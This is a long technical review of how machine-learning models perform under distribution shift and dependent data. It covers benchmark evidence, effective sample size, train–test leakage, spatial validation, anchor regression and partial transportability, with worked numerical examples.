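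Miller and colleagues give a simple theory of why this might happen. There are two equally common classes, whose data form round clouds centred at μ and −μ in d dimensions, each with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies μ by α, adds a vector of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Substituting these into the formula gives

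Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖).

In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is small, of order 1/√d. The remaining terms give a straight line with slope α/γ. If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 90% falls to about 82%, and an accuracy of 99% falls to about 95%.

The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. If an opponent who knows θ chooses Δ, the last term can be large and the line can fail to hold. The theorem in favour of causal predictors allows for such an opponent, but a new batch of photographs is more like the random shift.

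Exceptions also occur without an opponent. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. This is worrying because a hospital that buys diagnostic software is in a similar situation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can even make the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data negative. Still, the usual pattern is common enough that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), which compares language models on several shifted datasets, treats it as a trivial effect to remove before looking for anything more interesting.

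Also, most of the models on the line came from standard training on the same data. The line shows that improving such a model usually helps elsewhere, but Miller and colleagues leave open whether some other approach would help more.

### Why more varied data can help

In the two-feature example, where g is how strongly the disease affects the symptom score, ERM trained at g = 1 has an error of 3.5 at g = −1. If half of the training data come from each kind of clinic, the symptom's correlation with the disease cancels out in the pooled data, so ERM uses X₁ alone. It therefore learns the causal predictor without a causal graph or a record of which clinic each patient came from.

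Even a little variety helps. If half of the data have g = 1 and half have g = 0, ERM gives the symptom a weight of 2/7 and exposure a weight of 6/7. The error at g = −1 is then about 1.9, which is still high but much lower than 3.5. But the training data have to vary in the respect that will later change.

A model that adapts to its environment could do better than either. In this example the covariance between exposure and symptom score is exactly g, so we can estimate g from a batch of patients at a new clinic before anyone has diagnosed them. A model that took this covariance as an input could use the symptom with the correct sign, and its error would be 0.5 at both g = 1 and g = −1, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. Reddy and colleagues recommend learning environment-specific relationships of this kind. I think this is the best argument against dropping unstable features, although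 it assumes that exposure affects the disease in the same way everywhere.

Large models provide some evidence that variety helps. *Walrus* (2025) describes a model for simulating fluids and similar physical systems. More diverse pretraining (initial training on broad data) made its results worse overall on the pretraining tasks but clearly better on new ones. A developer who looked only at the original tasks would have chosen the narrower data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that extra data helped language models whatever its distribution, provided the model was large enough and trained long enough. The paper says this is unlikely to hold for data that are wrong about the target, such as many repetitions of a false statement about the capital of France. Conflicting answers may therefore do harm where varied inputs do not.

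### Whether the new domains were really new

A well-known example of robustness through varied data is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions from the web. CLIP did well on sketches and paintings, where earlier image classifiers trained on photographs did poorly. Many researchers took this as evidence that broad training lets a model handle kinds of images it has never seen.

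Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues reply in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that CLIP's training data included renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained classifiers to separate renditions from natural images. Using these classifiers, they found that at least 7.9% of a web dataset of about 200 million images, or about 16 million, were renditions. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from the training data but left in about 11 million other renditions.

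They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million natural images, and again on 57 million images drawn at random from the same web dataset. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed the two kinds of image.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
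| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training set contained no renditions. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there is little evidence that more natural images alone would close the gap.

This is a convincing reply to the claim that large models cope with unseen domains, at least for CLIP and drawings. It is a much weaker argument against collecting varied data. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one percentage point. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that a model trained on more natural images needs far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy, so some of what it learns from natural images helps with renditions. But a developer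 who relies on broad data needs to know what is in it, because a good score on sketches is little evidence of how the model will perform on a kind of image that the web doesn't contain.

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, find a related limit after further training. They divided the images in five DomainBed datasets by how well a CLIP model already matched each one with its correct label. The best single method averaged 84.7% accuracy on the well-matched images and 57.1% on the others. Part of this gap exists because the second group is harder, since even a model trained on the target domain scored 91.0% on the first group and 75.8% on the second.

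Specialised methods beat ERM by up to 10 points on the poorly matched images, so the claim that nothing improves on ERM no longer holds. The successful methods mostly keep the model close to its pretrained state or average its weights over training. CORAL, which makes features look alike across domains, scored 45.8%, slightly below ERM's 47.0%. The gains therefore came from preserving what the model learned in pretraining, which fits the case for keeping information better than the case for discarding it.

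### Benchmarks in 2026

More recent results on DomainBed look similar. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on four of the datasets. With the same standard network, ERM averages 59.8%, IRM 52.2% and the best specialised method 61.9%. ERM with a newer network also averages 61.9%, so changing the network helped as much as changing the algorithm. Researchers continue to report improvements, however. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) remove the weights that different training domains pull in opposite directions, and report that removing about 40% of the weights improves accuracy in new domains.

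Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test outside ordinary images, reported in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video with sound. They tuned ERM and eight specialised methods in the same way, and concluded that the specialised methods improve on ERM only marginally.

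"Marginal" fairly describes some of these results but not all of them. For judging sentiment from video, sound and text, the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%. For recognising kitchen activities from video and sound, the best scored 64.9% and ERM 59.8%. For diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, the best scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%, a difference large enough to matter in a factory. But it is hard to know which method to pick, because the one that did best on kitchen activities came last on motor faults, behind ERM. These methods also mostly try to balance or align the kinds of input, so the study is only indirect evidence about causal features.

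The motor data also show how much variety in the training data can matter. When Dong and colleagues trained on three operating conditions and tested on the fourth, accuracy was between 71% and 84%, depending on the method. When they trained on only the first condition, accuracy on the fourth was between 2% and 18%. The improvement may have come from one added condition that resembled the fourth, but a developer would still benefit from collecting data under that condition.

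Large pretrained models did very well on one test and badly on another. On a dataset of actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters, a large version of CLIP averaged 91.1% with no training on the task, against 71.0% for the best specialised method and 92.8% for a model trained on the target domain. On kitchen activities filmed from the cook's point of view, the best pretrained model scored 39.7%, against 59.8% for ERM. Dong and colleagues attribute the first result to web-scale training that covers changes in visual style well. They also note that these models can't take inputs like vibration.

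In medicine, broad pretraining helps but seems to need further adaptation. *Human Knowledge Integrated Multi-modal Learning for Single Source Domain Generalization* (2026) tests MedGemma, a medical model that handles images and text, on grading diabetic eye disease. MedGemma averaged 71.7% without training on the task and did better after ordinary ERM training, which several specialised methods failed to beat. However, *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that further ERM training of a pretrained model for medical scans did significantly worse under shift, on every dataset, than a specialised method that left the pretrained features unchanged.

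## The case for treating dependence as a sampling problem

Developers usually choose between predictors by comparing test scores, and a test score can be badly wrong even if nothing in the world has changed. A classifier that trained on some of a patient's scans may recognise that patient in the test set, and its score is then poor evidence of how well it will work on new patients. Many statisticians see this as a sampling problem. They agree that dependence between data points is common and harmful, but think developers can deal with it without a causal theory of the disease, by choosing carefully which cases to collect and which to hold back for testing.

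Dependence within the test set makes an accuracy estimate less precise than it looks. Dependence between the training and test sets makes the estimate too high on average, and a larger test set of the same kind won't correct that.

### How much a correlated sample is worth

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on n images, m from each patient. Each answer scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Let σ² be the variance of a score and r the correlation between two scores from the same patient. Assume that scores from different patients are independent.

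One patient's total score has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ², because it contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Adding up the n/m patients and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall accuracy:

σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / n

For n independent images the variance would be σ²/n. The hospital's images are therefore worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones, which is the effective sample size.

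With 10,000 images from 100 patients and r = 0.5, the denominator is 50.5 and the effective sample size is about 198. If the classifier gets 90% right, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or 2.1 percentage points. A developer who treated the images as independent would report 0.3 points.

| Patients | Images per patient | Total images | Effective sample size (r = 0.5) | Standard error of a 90% accuracy |
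|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,818 | 0.7 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.3 points |

Ten images per patient provide nearly as much information as a hundred, and no number of images from these 100 patients could provide more than 200 independent images would. Recruiting more patients helps far more than taking more images of each one.

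Tests of language models have the same problem, because many include several questions about one passage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a standard error from the social sciences that also handles groups of unequal size. For every pair of questions in the same group, it adds the product of their deviations from the average score. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51 points. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) assumes approximately independent trials when calculating sample sizes for safety tests.

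These corrections need enough groups, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50. It reports that with 11 to 20 groups, a significance test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports simulations in which only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

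The data alone can't determine whether to make the correction. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017) shows that the ordinary and grouped standard errors can each be correct for a different target. The ordinary standard error of 0.3 points is right if the hospital wants to know the classifier's accuracy over all images of these 100 patients and drew its 10,000 images from them at random. The grouped standard error of 2.1 points is right for accuracy on future patients.

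### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when information that a model won't have in use improves its test score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage affecting 294 papers. Some of the papers used features that reveal the answer, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. In others, the training and test sets included data from the same people.

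*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this second kind of leakage with four imaginary people, who each contribute ten records. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If a developer splits the records at random, the classifier can memorise that 0.4 means healthy and 0.6 means ill, and it scores 100%. If the developer holds out whole people, accuracy falls to roughly 50%, which is no better than guessing.

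Saeb and colleagues then used 10,299 motion-sensor records from phones carried by 30 people during six activities. When they split the data by record, the error in recognising the activity was about 2%, even with data from only two people. When they held out whole people, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30. They also ran a simulation in which they could calculate the true error on new people, and splitting by person gave a much closer estimate of it than splitting by record.

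Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 studies that made clinical predictions from phones or wearable sensors and found that 28 had split their data by record. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13% in the ones that split by person. The studies covered different tasks, so this gap is weaker evidence than the comparison on a single dataset.

The effect can be larger for medical images. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, tested neural networks on brain scans, each made up of many two-dimensional slices. On one dataset, accuracy was 94% when they split the slices at random and 66% when they kept each person's slices together. These figures come from a review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, which found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible results.

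Correcting leakage can also change which method looks best. Kapoor and Narayanan rechecked 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four, the only ones that had claimed complex models beat logistic regression. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three of them and shrank in the fourth from 0.14 to 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Splitting the data by country would not have been enough to catch this leakage, because it came from how researchers had filled in missing values and from features that stood in for the outcome.

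### Matching the split to the use

The remedy for dependence between the training and test sets is to make the split resemble the intended use. *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation* (Keevers, 2019), a report for the Australian defence department, gives the example of predicting students' marks. A developer should hold out individual students if the model will predict marks for new students at schools already in the data, and whole schools if it will predict marks at new schools. For forecasts, the test data should come later than the training data, often with a gap between them.

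Maps are harder to split, because land doesn't come in ready-made groups. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used inventories covering 11.8 million trees in central Africa to train a model that predicts the forest biomass of one-kilometre squares from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil. With a random split, the model appeared to explain 53% of the variation. When they divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out one cluster at a time, the figure was 14%. When they removed all training squares within 100 kilometres of each test square, it was close to zero.

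A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full one. Ploton and colleagues conclude that the full model had mostly used the climate and satellite data to locate each square, and then predicted a biomass like that of nearby forest. They could predict a square's coordinates from those data to within about 25 kilometres.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied with the sampling view in its purest form in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A finished map has a fixed error at every square, and its accuracy is an average over those squares. If someone picks squares independently at random and measures them, the sampled errors are independent because the choices were, however much neighbouring squares resemble each other. The accuracy estimate is then unbiased, and nobody has to keep test squares away from training squares.

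They tested this on a biomass map of part of the Amazon, which they treated as the truth so that they could calculate the real error. Across 500 repetitions, a fresh random sample gave unbiased estimates of that error. Random splits of the training data gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training squares were spread across the map, but underestimated the error when the squares were clustered. Splits that forced test squares to be far from training squares overestimated the error in every case.

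The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The African inventories came from logging concessions, which form dense clusters with large gaps between them, and Wadoux and colleagues also found random splits too optimistic for clustered data. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) extended the Amazon simulation and tried a compromise in which test squares were about as far from training squares as the rest of the map was. This worked well for scattered, patchy and clustered samples.

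It did not work when the model had to predict an entirely new region, where even the adapted split overestimated accuracy. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy only for places that resemble the training data, and they still consider a random sample of the mapped area the only unbiased method. I find this persuasive for maps of existing forests. But random sampling requires access to the whole population of interest, which is impossible when that population includes future cases.

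### Shared causes and unknown groups

The formula for effective sample size takes r as given, but the correlation usually has a cause. Suppose each score is u + v, where u is an effect shared by all images from one scanner and v is independent noise. Then r is the share of the variance that comes from u, and once we know u the scores are independent. Insurance claims work in a similar way. Claims from two houses in the path of one storm are correlated, but they may be nearly independent given the wind speed at each house. (Records that are independent given one shared cause can still be exchangeable, even though they aren't i.i.d.)

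Dependence between the rows of a dataset is often a sign of a missing column. Gaël Varoquaux says in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) that dependence between observations in applied work comes largely from unobserved confounding effects. The publication is a set of three commentaries on the paper by Saeb and colleagues.

A developer who doesn't know about a shared cause can't correct for it. Suppose 10,000 patients contribute one image each, all from the same scanner, and differences between scanners account for 10% of the variance in scores (r = 0.1). Splitting by patient doesn't help, and the developer can't estimate r because the data come from only one scanner. As evidence about scanners in general, the images are equivalent to 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.1), or about 10, independent ones. The standard error of a 90% accuracy would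 be about 9.5 percentage points.

Keevers raises the same difficulty, noting that a modified split requires the right grouping, which developers may not know beforehand. Sometimes they could find the grouping but don't check. According to *MalariaNet*, a popular set of 27,558 blood cell images comes from about 200 patient slides, and researchers usually split it by cell even though every filename identifies the slide. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental imaging, could confirm a split by patient in only 4 of 16 publications.

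In other cases the information no longer exists. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention* uses a public set of brain scans with all patient identifiers removed. After a random split, 91% of the test slices had a near-match in the training data. *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* notes that software can find near-copies without identifiers, but that finding different images of the same patient requires records that public collections often omit.

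Statisticians can fairly reply that grouping data takes much less knowledge than building a causal model. To split the data by scanner, a developer needs a list of which images came from which scanner, but doesn't need to know how the scanner or the disease affects the images.

In the first of the three commentaries, Max Little doubts that splitting by person is always right. He describes a model in which each record comes from a randomly chosen person. Records then depend on the person's identity but not on each other, so a random split satisfies the i.i.d. assumption, while holding out whole people gives the training and test sets different distributions. As evidence, he cites medical data in which successive records from one person were almost uncorrelated.

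That evidence is inconclusive because correlating successive records within one person removes the person's average, the u in the formula above, so the result can be near zero even if everyone has a distinctive level. Little's argument works if the classifier will only be used on the same people. If it will be used on new people, their averages are new draws too, and the test should hold out all the records of some people.

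Little argues more convincingly that changing the split doesn't remove a confounder. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than all the ill ones, a classifier can score well by detecting age, even when the developer tests it on people who weren't in the training data. Little and colleagues also describe a way to test for such a problem. Older people move more in brain scanners, so researchers who wanted to predict age from scans tested their model on a subset in which age and movement were uncorrelated. They could do this only because they already suspected that movement was a confounder.

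### When the mechanism changes

A well-designed split measures how well a model performs across differences already in the data. In the two-feature example, suppose a developer has data from ten clinics and g, the effect of the disease on the symptom score, is 1 in all of them. Holding out one clinic at a time would correctly favour the mixed predictor for clinics like these, but it would not show that the causal predictor does better at a clinic with g = −1. If one of the ten clinics had g = −1, holding it out would reveal this.

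Splitting by time has the same limit. Keevers describes Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from searches. Its estimates matched official figures in 2007 but got the timing and intensity of outbreaks wrong between 2009 and 2012. The exact cause is unclear, though he suspects changes to the search engine and in people's behaviour. Testing on later data helps only if the relationship between the training and test periods continues afterwards, so Keevers recommends monitoring a system after release and treating validation as an initial check.

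### When data points affect each other

If two patients share a scanner, conditioning on the scanner can make their records independent. This doesn't work if one patient infects the other, because the causal arrow then runs from one row of the data to another. Researchers call it interference when what happens to one unit affects another unit's outcome.

In an invented example, an unvaccinated person's risk of catching a disease is 40% multiplied by the unvaccinated share of their town, and vaccination halves a person's risk. In towns where 20% of people are vaccinated, the risk is 32% without the vaccine and 16% with it. A model trained on a random sample of residents would learn these figures correctly, and a held-out sample would confirm them. If the towns then vaccinated 80% of people, the model would predict that 19% of residents get infected, when the true figure would be about 5%.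 The model would be wrong, despite a good sample and no change in anyone's biology, because it treated a risk that depends on other people as a fact about the individual.

Under the sampling view, a partial answer is to make the town the unit of analysis. Developers can sample whole towns, hold out whole towns and include the vaccination rate as a feature. This works if infections rarely spread between towns and the vaccination rate varies enough among them. The sample size is then closer to the number of towns than to the number of residents. If everyone in the country can infect everyone else, there may be only one unit.

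Predictions can also alter later data, as when someone trades on a stock forecast and the trade moves the price. Keevers points out that testing a trading strategy on held-out prices then gives the wrong answer. Splitting the prices differently doesn't help, because none of them include the effect of the strategy's own orders. The developer needs extra data or a model of that effect.

The same can happen in a hospital. Suppose a model flags patients who have a 30% risk of a complication, while the others have a 15% risk. Doctors treat everyone the model flags, which cuts their risk to 10%. In the next year's data, the flagged patients do better than the others, so a test on those data would count the flags as mistakes because the treatment worked. A model retrained without a record of the treatment would rank the same patients as the safest, and if doctors then stopped treating them, their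 risk would return to 30%.

Recording the treatment isn't enough here, because every flagged patient was treated. The hospital could withhold treatment from a few flagged patients at random, which would be an intervention as well as a sampling design. If that is unethical, the hospital has to assume something about how well the treatment works, and splitting the existing records differently can't replace that assumption.

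## The case for guarding only against plausible shifts

A developer who knows roughly how far a symptom's link to a disease could change can give the symptom partial weight instead of using it fully or dropping it. In the two-feature example, X₁ is a cause of the disease, X₂ is a symptom score, and g is how strongly the disease affects that score. Suppose doctors know that treatments elsewhere can weaken this effect by up to half, but never strengthen or reverse it, so g lies between 0.5 and 1. Under the worst-case theorem, using X₁ alone is best because g can take any value, but when g stays within this range, a model that also gives X₂ partial weight does better.

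| Predictor | g = 1 (training) | g = 0.5 | Worst error for g from 0.5 to 1 | g = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 3.5 |
| 0.8X₁ + 0.4X₂ | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.48 |

No linear predictor can have a worst error below 0.8 over this range, because 0.8 is the lowest error a linear predictor can have at g = 0.5. Refitting at g = 0.5 gives the weights 0.8 and 0.4, and their error is below 0.8 everywhere else in the range.

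The lower limit on g matters much more than the upper one. The compromise keeps its error at or below 0.8 until g reaches 2.5, so a mistake about the upper limit would do little harm. But if g could be 0, the symptom might be pure noise, and no predictor could guarantee an error below 1. The causal predictor guarantees an error of 1, so it is the best choice for any range that includes zero. On the middle view, a developer who can't rule out that the symptom becomes useless should therefore use the causal predictor, as its defenders recommend.

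### Choosing which distributions to guard against

Distributionally robust optimisation is the general version of this calculation. The developer specifies a set of distributions and picks the predictor whose highest expected error over that set is lowest:

minimise over predictors f: the maximum over distributions Q in the set of E_Q[loss of f]

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows how the set of distributions to guard against determines the solution for linear models. If the set contains only the training distribution, the solution is ordinary least squares, which is empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with squared error. If it contains the distributions produced by every possible intervention on the features, the solution is the causal coefficients.

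Some familiar methods guard against a particular set of shifts. Suppose that, once a model is in use, its measurements contain extra independent noise, with a variance of up to γ for each feature. A feature with coefficient b then adds at most γb² to the error, so the worst-case error is the training error plus γ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Ridge regression minimises this quantity, though statisticians normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise in a small sample.

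Another version, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the highest error among the training domains. With data from clinics at g = 0.5 and g = 1, it would produce the compromise in the table. With clinics at g = 0 and g = 1, it would use X₁ alone, whereas ERM on the pooled data would still give the symptom some weight. But group DRO protects only against changes seen across the training domains, and a new clinic may differ more than they do.

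### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler and colleagues designed anchor regression to guard against shifts like those in the training data, but larger. It uses an anchor, a variable that affects the system from outside, such as which hospital a patient attended or which batch an experiment belonged to. If the anchor is the hospital, the mean squared error has two parts. One comes from each hospital's average error, and the other from variation around those averages. Anchor regression minimises

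(error from variation within hospitals) + γ × (error from hospital averages).

The penalty γ sets the weight on differences between hospitals. At γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary mean squared error, so minimizing it gives least squares. As γ grows, the result approaches instrumental variables regression, a method economists use to estimate causal effects. This limit gives the causal coefficients only under extra assumptions, mainly that the hospital affects the target only through the measured features.

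The main theorem does not need those assumptions. It requires linear relationships and covers shifts that add some amount to the variables, in the same directions as the anchor moved them during training. Anchor regression minimises the highest mean squared error over all such shifts up to √γ times as large as the training ones, so setting γ = 4 guards against shifts up to twice as large. If the anchor also moved the target or a hidden variable in training, the guarantee covers larger shifts of that kind too, which the worst-case theorem for causal predictors does not.

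Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example that could describe the activity of three genes, one of them (H) unobserved:

- X := A + H + noise
- Y := X + 2H + noise

The batch A is +1 or −1, and H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Least squares gives 1.67 because X is also correlated with H. Solving for general γ gives a coefficient of 1 + 2/(γ + 2), which is 1.29 at γ = 5. If a new batch shifts X by t, a predictor with coefficient b has error (1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

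| Shift in X | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 3.67 | 4.10 | 5 |
| 1.8 | 4.66 | 4.28 | 5 |
| 2.24 (the limit for γ = 5) | 5.44 | 4.43 | 5 |
| 4 | 10.33 | 5.33 | 5 |

Anchor regression does better than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches about 3.5, well beyond the limit anchor regression was set for. In a second example, the shift affects the hidden gene instead, and the causal coefficient does worse than both alternatives at every size of shift.

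However, anchor regression would not help in the two-feature example, because a change in g alters a slope rather than adding an amount to a variable. All the variables have mean zero in every clinic, so the average error in each clinic is zero whatever weights the developer chooses. The penalty therefore has no effect, and anchor regression gives the same answer as least squares for every γ. A developer needs to know what kind of shift to expect as well as how large it might be.

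### Naming the mechanisms that may change

Sometimes a developer knows which mechanisms could change but not by how much. For this case, *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) defines the stable blanket, a subset of the Markov blanket. The Markov blanket is the smallest set of features that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting the target. When there are no hidden confounders, it consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

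To find the stable blanket, the developer first removes every direct effect of the target whose mechanism may change, along with everything downstream of those effects. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining features that makes the others irrelevant to predicting the target. For example, if a new drug might suppress coughing, the developer must also remove sore throat as a feature if coughing causes it, even though coughing still causes sore throats as before.

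Pfister and colleagues assume the target's own mechanism stays fixed. They prove that the stable blanket gives the lowest mean squared error of all feature sets whose relation to the target stays the same under every allowed change. The stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket if no mechanism can change, and only the target's direct causes if every feature's mechanism can change.

An example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, shows how much the extra features help. The target, skin cancer, is the sum of its two causes plus noise. Each of its two symptoms is the target plus noise, and every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, one symptom's average shifts by t because people there have a different skin tone.

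| Features | Error in the new population |
|---|---|
| Two causes | 1 |
| Two causes and the stable symptom (the stable blanket) | 1/2 |
| All four features | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The stable blanket halves the causal predictor's error at no risk if the developer is right about which symptom is stable. It is still too conservative for small shifts, because using all four features is better until t reaches about 1.22.

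Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, use the same kind of knowledge to calculate how badly a given model could perform in a new domain. The developer supplies data from one or more source domains and a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ in the new domain. Many causal models will fit both the data and the graph, and the worst case is the highest error that any of them implies for the new domain. They call this problem partial transportability because the data and graph may limit the error without determining it.

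Their smallest example has a feature X and a target Y that are each 0 or 1, with a hidden variable that may affect both. However complicated the hidden variable is, only the value of X and the way Y responds to X matter. Y can always be 0, always be 1, copy X, or do the opposite. Combining these four responses with the two values of X gives eight probabilities that describe each domain. The probabilities must reproduce the source data, and if two domains share a mechanism, the probabilities for that mechanism must match. Finding the highest error under these constraints is a linear programme, which standard software can solve. A classifier that predicts the opposite of X has errors of about 11% and 6% in the two source domains, and its worst-case error in the new domain is 18%.

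For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the list of probabilities with neural networks. They also train classifiers by repeatedly finding the worst domain for the current classifier, generating data from that domain, and retraining to minimise the highest error over all the domains found so far. In one simulation, the most robust predictor wasn't the causal one. A classifier that used the target's ten causes had an error of 20% in every domain, while the classifier trained with their method used a single effect of the target instead of the causes and had a worst-case error of 5%.

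They also tested the method on Colored MNIST, a digit dataset in which colour is misleading. The graph marked the link between colour and label as one that might change. ERM had a worst-case error of 95%, group DRO 90% and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) 65%, all worse than guessing at random. Their method had an error of about 25%, the same as a classifier trained on grey images. They caution that the comparison is unequal, because only their method had the graph. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the value of a correct graph than of how the algorithms compare.

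### Who supplies the bounds

The main objection to the middle view is that all these methods need someone to say what can change, and there may be nobody who knows. The training data can't settle it. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied anchor regression and a version built on decision trees to 400,000 intensive-care patients in nine databases. One task was to predict creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. With a suitable penalty, the tree version reduced the mean squared error by about 1% on four databases and about 3% on one from a Chinese children's hospital. Other settings showed no improvement. These gains are small, though for some databases a model trained only on local patients would need about twice as many patients to match the improvement.

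Londschien and colleagues tried to choose the penalty γ by holding out one training database at a time and picking the value that worked best on average. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was reasonable for hospitals like those in the training data but too small for the three databases they had set aside as the most different.

Even an expert who correctly guessed the size of the shift could choose the wrong γ, because in the linear version the best γ also depended on an ordinary penalty on large coefficients. When Londschien and colleagues made that penalty ten times stronger, the best γ fell by a factor of about ten.

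A wrong bound can lead to large errors. If a clinic had g = −1, the compromise predictor's error would be 2.48, which is worse than always guessing zero. In partial transportability, the calculated worst case may be false if the developer marked a mechanism as fixed and it changes. Developers may also be tempted to assume a narrow range because it makes the guaranteed error look smaller.

Defenders of the middle view can reply that the alternatives rely on bounds too. A causal predictor's guarantee allows unlimited changes to the features but none to the target's mechanism, and a standard test score allows no change at all. A hospital can at least check a stated range. In the two-feature example, a new clinic can estimate g by regressing symptom scores on exposure in undiagnosed patients. With 200 patients and a true g of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.08, which is small enough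 to detect that the symptom has reversed but not to distinguish 0.5 from 0.4.

### When a few labelled cases are available

Diagnoses from the new clinic can replace some of this guesswork. Kostin and colleagues study a developer who has plenty of labelled data from a source domain and a few labelled cases from the new one. The developer is unsure of the causal graph, or of what has changed, and so has several candidate feature sets. For each set, the developer trains a linear model on the source data, then uses the new cases to choose among the models.

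How many cases this takes depends on the risk margin, the difference between a candidate's error in the new domain and the best candidate's. If the best candidate is close to the best possible linear predictor, it is enough for the margins to exceed roughly

log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled cases in the new domain).

With 1,000 candidates and 100 cases, this is about 0.07, ignoring constants. The result also assumes ample source data, bounded variables, and a minimum number of new cases that grows slightly faster than the number of features.

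Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases may require a margin of about the square root of that quantity, or 0.26 in this example. Kostin and colleagues do better with a two-step method. They split the new cases in half, fit a model to the first half, and discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If none survive, they use the new model. Otherwise they use the second half to combine the survivors into a weighted average, discard those far from the average, and repeat. The first step keeps the error from being much worse than if the developer had ignored the source data. Only candidates that survive the first step count towards the logarithm, so a long initial list may do little harm.

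They also prove that small margins limit what any method can achieve. If two candidates' errors differ by Δ and there are fewer than c/Δ labelled cases, for some constant c, no method can reliably get its error to within Δ/8 of the best possible, even with unlimited source data. This matches the positive result for two candidates, but it remains open whether the logarithm is necessary for longer lists. The limit matters less when the candidates are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one adds only Δ to the error.

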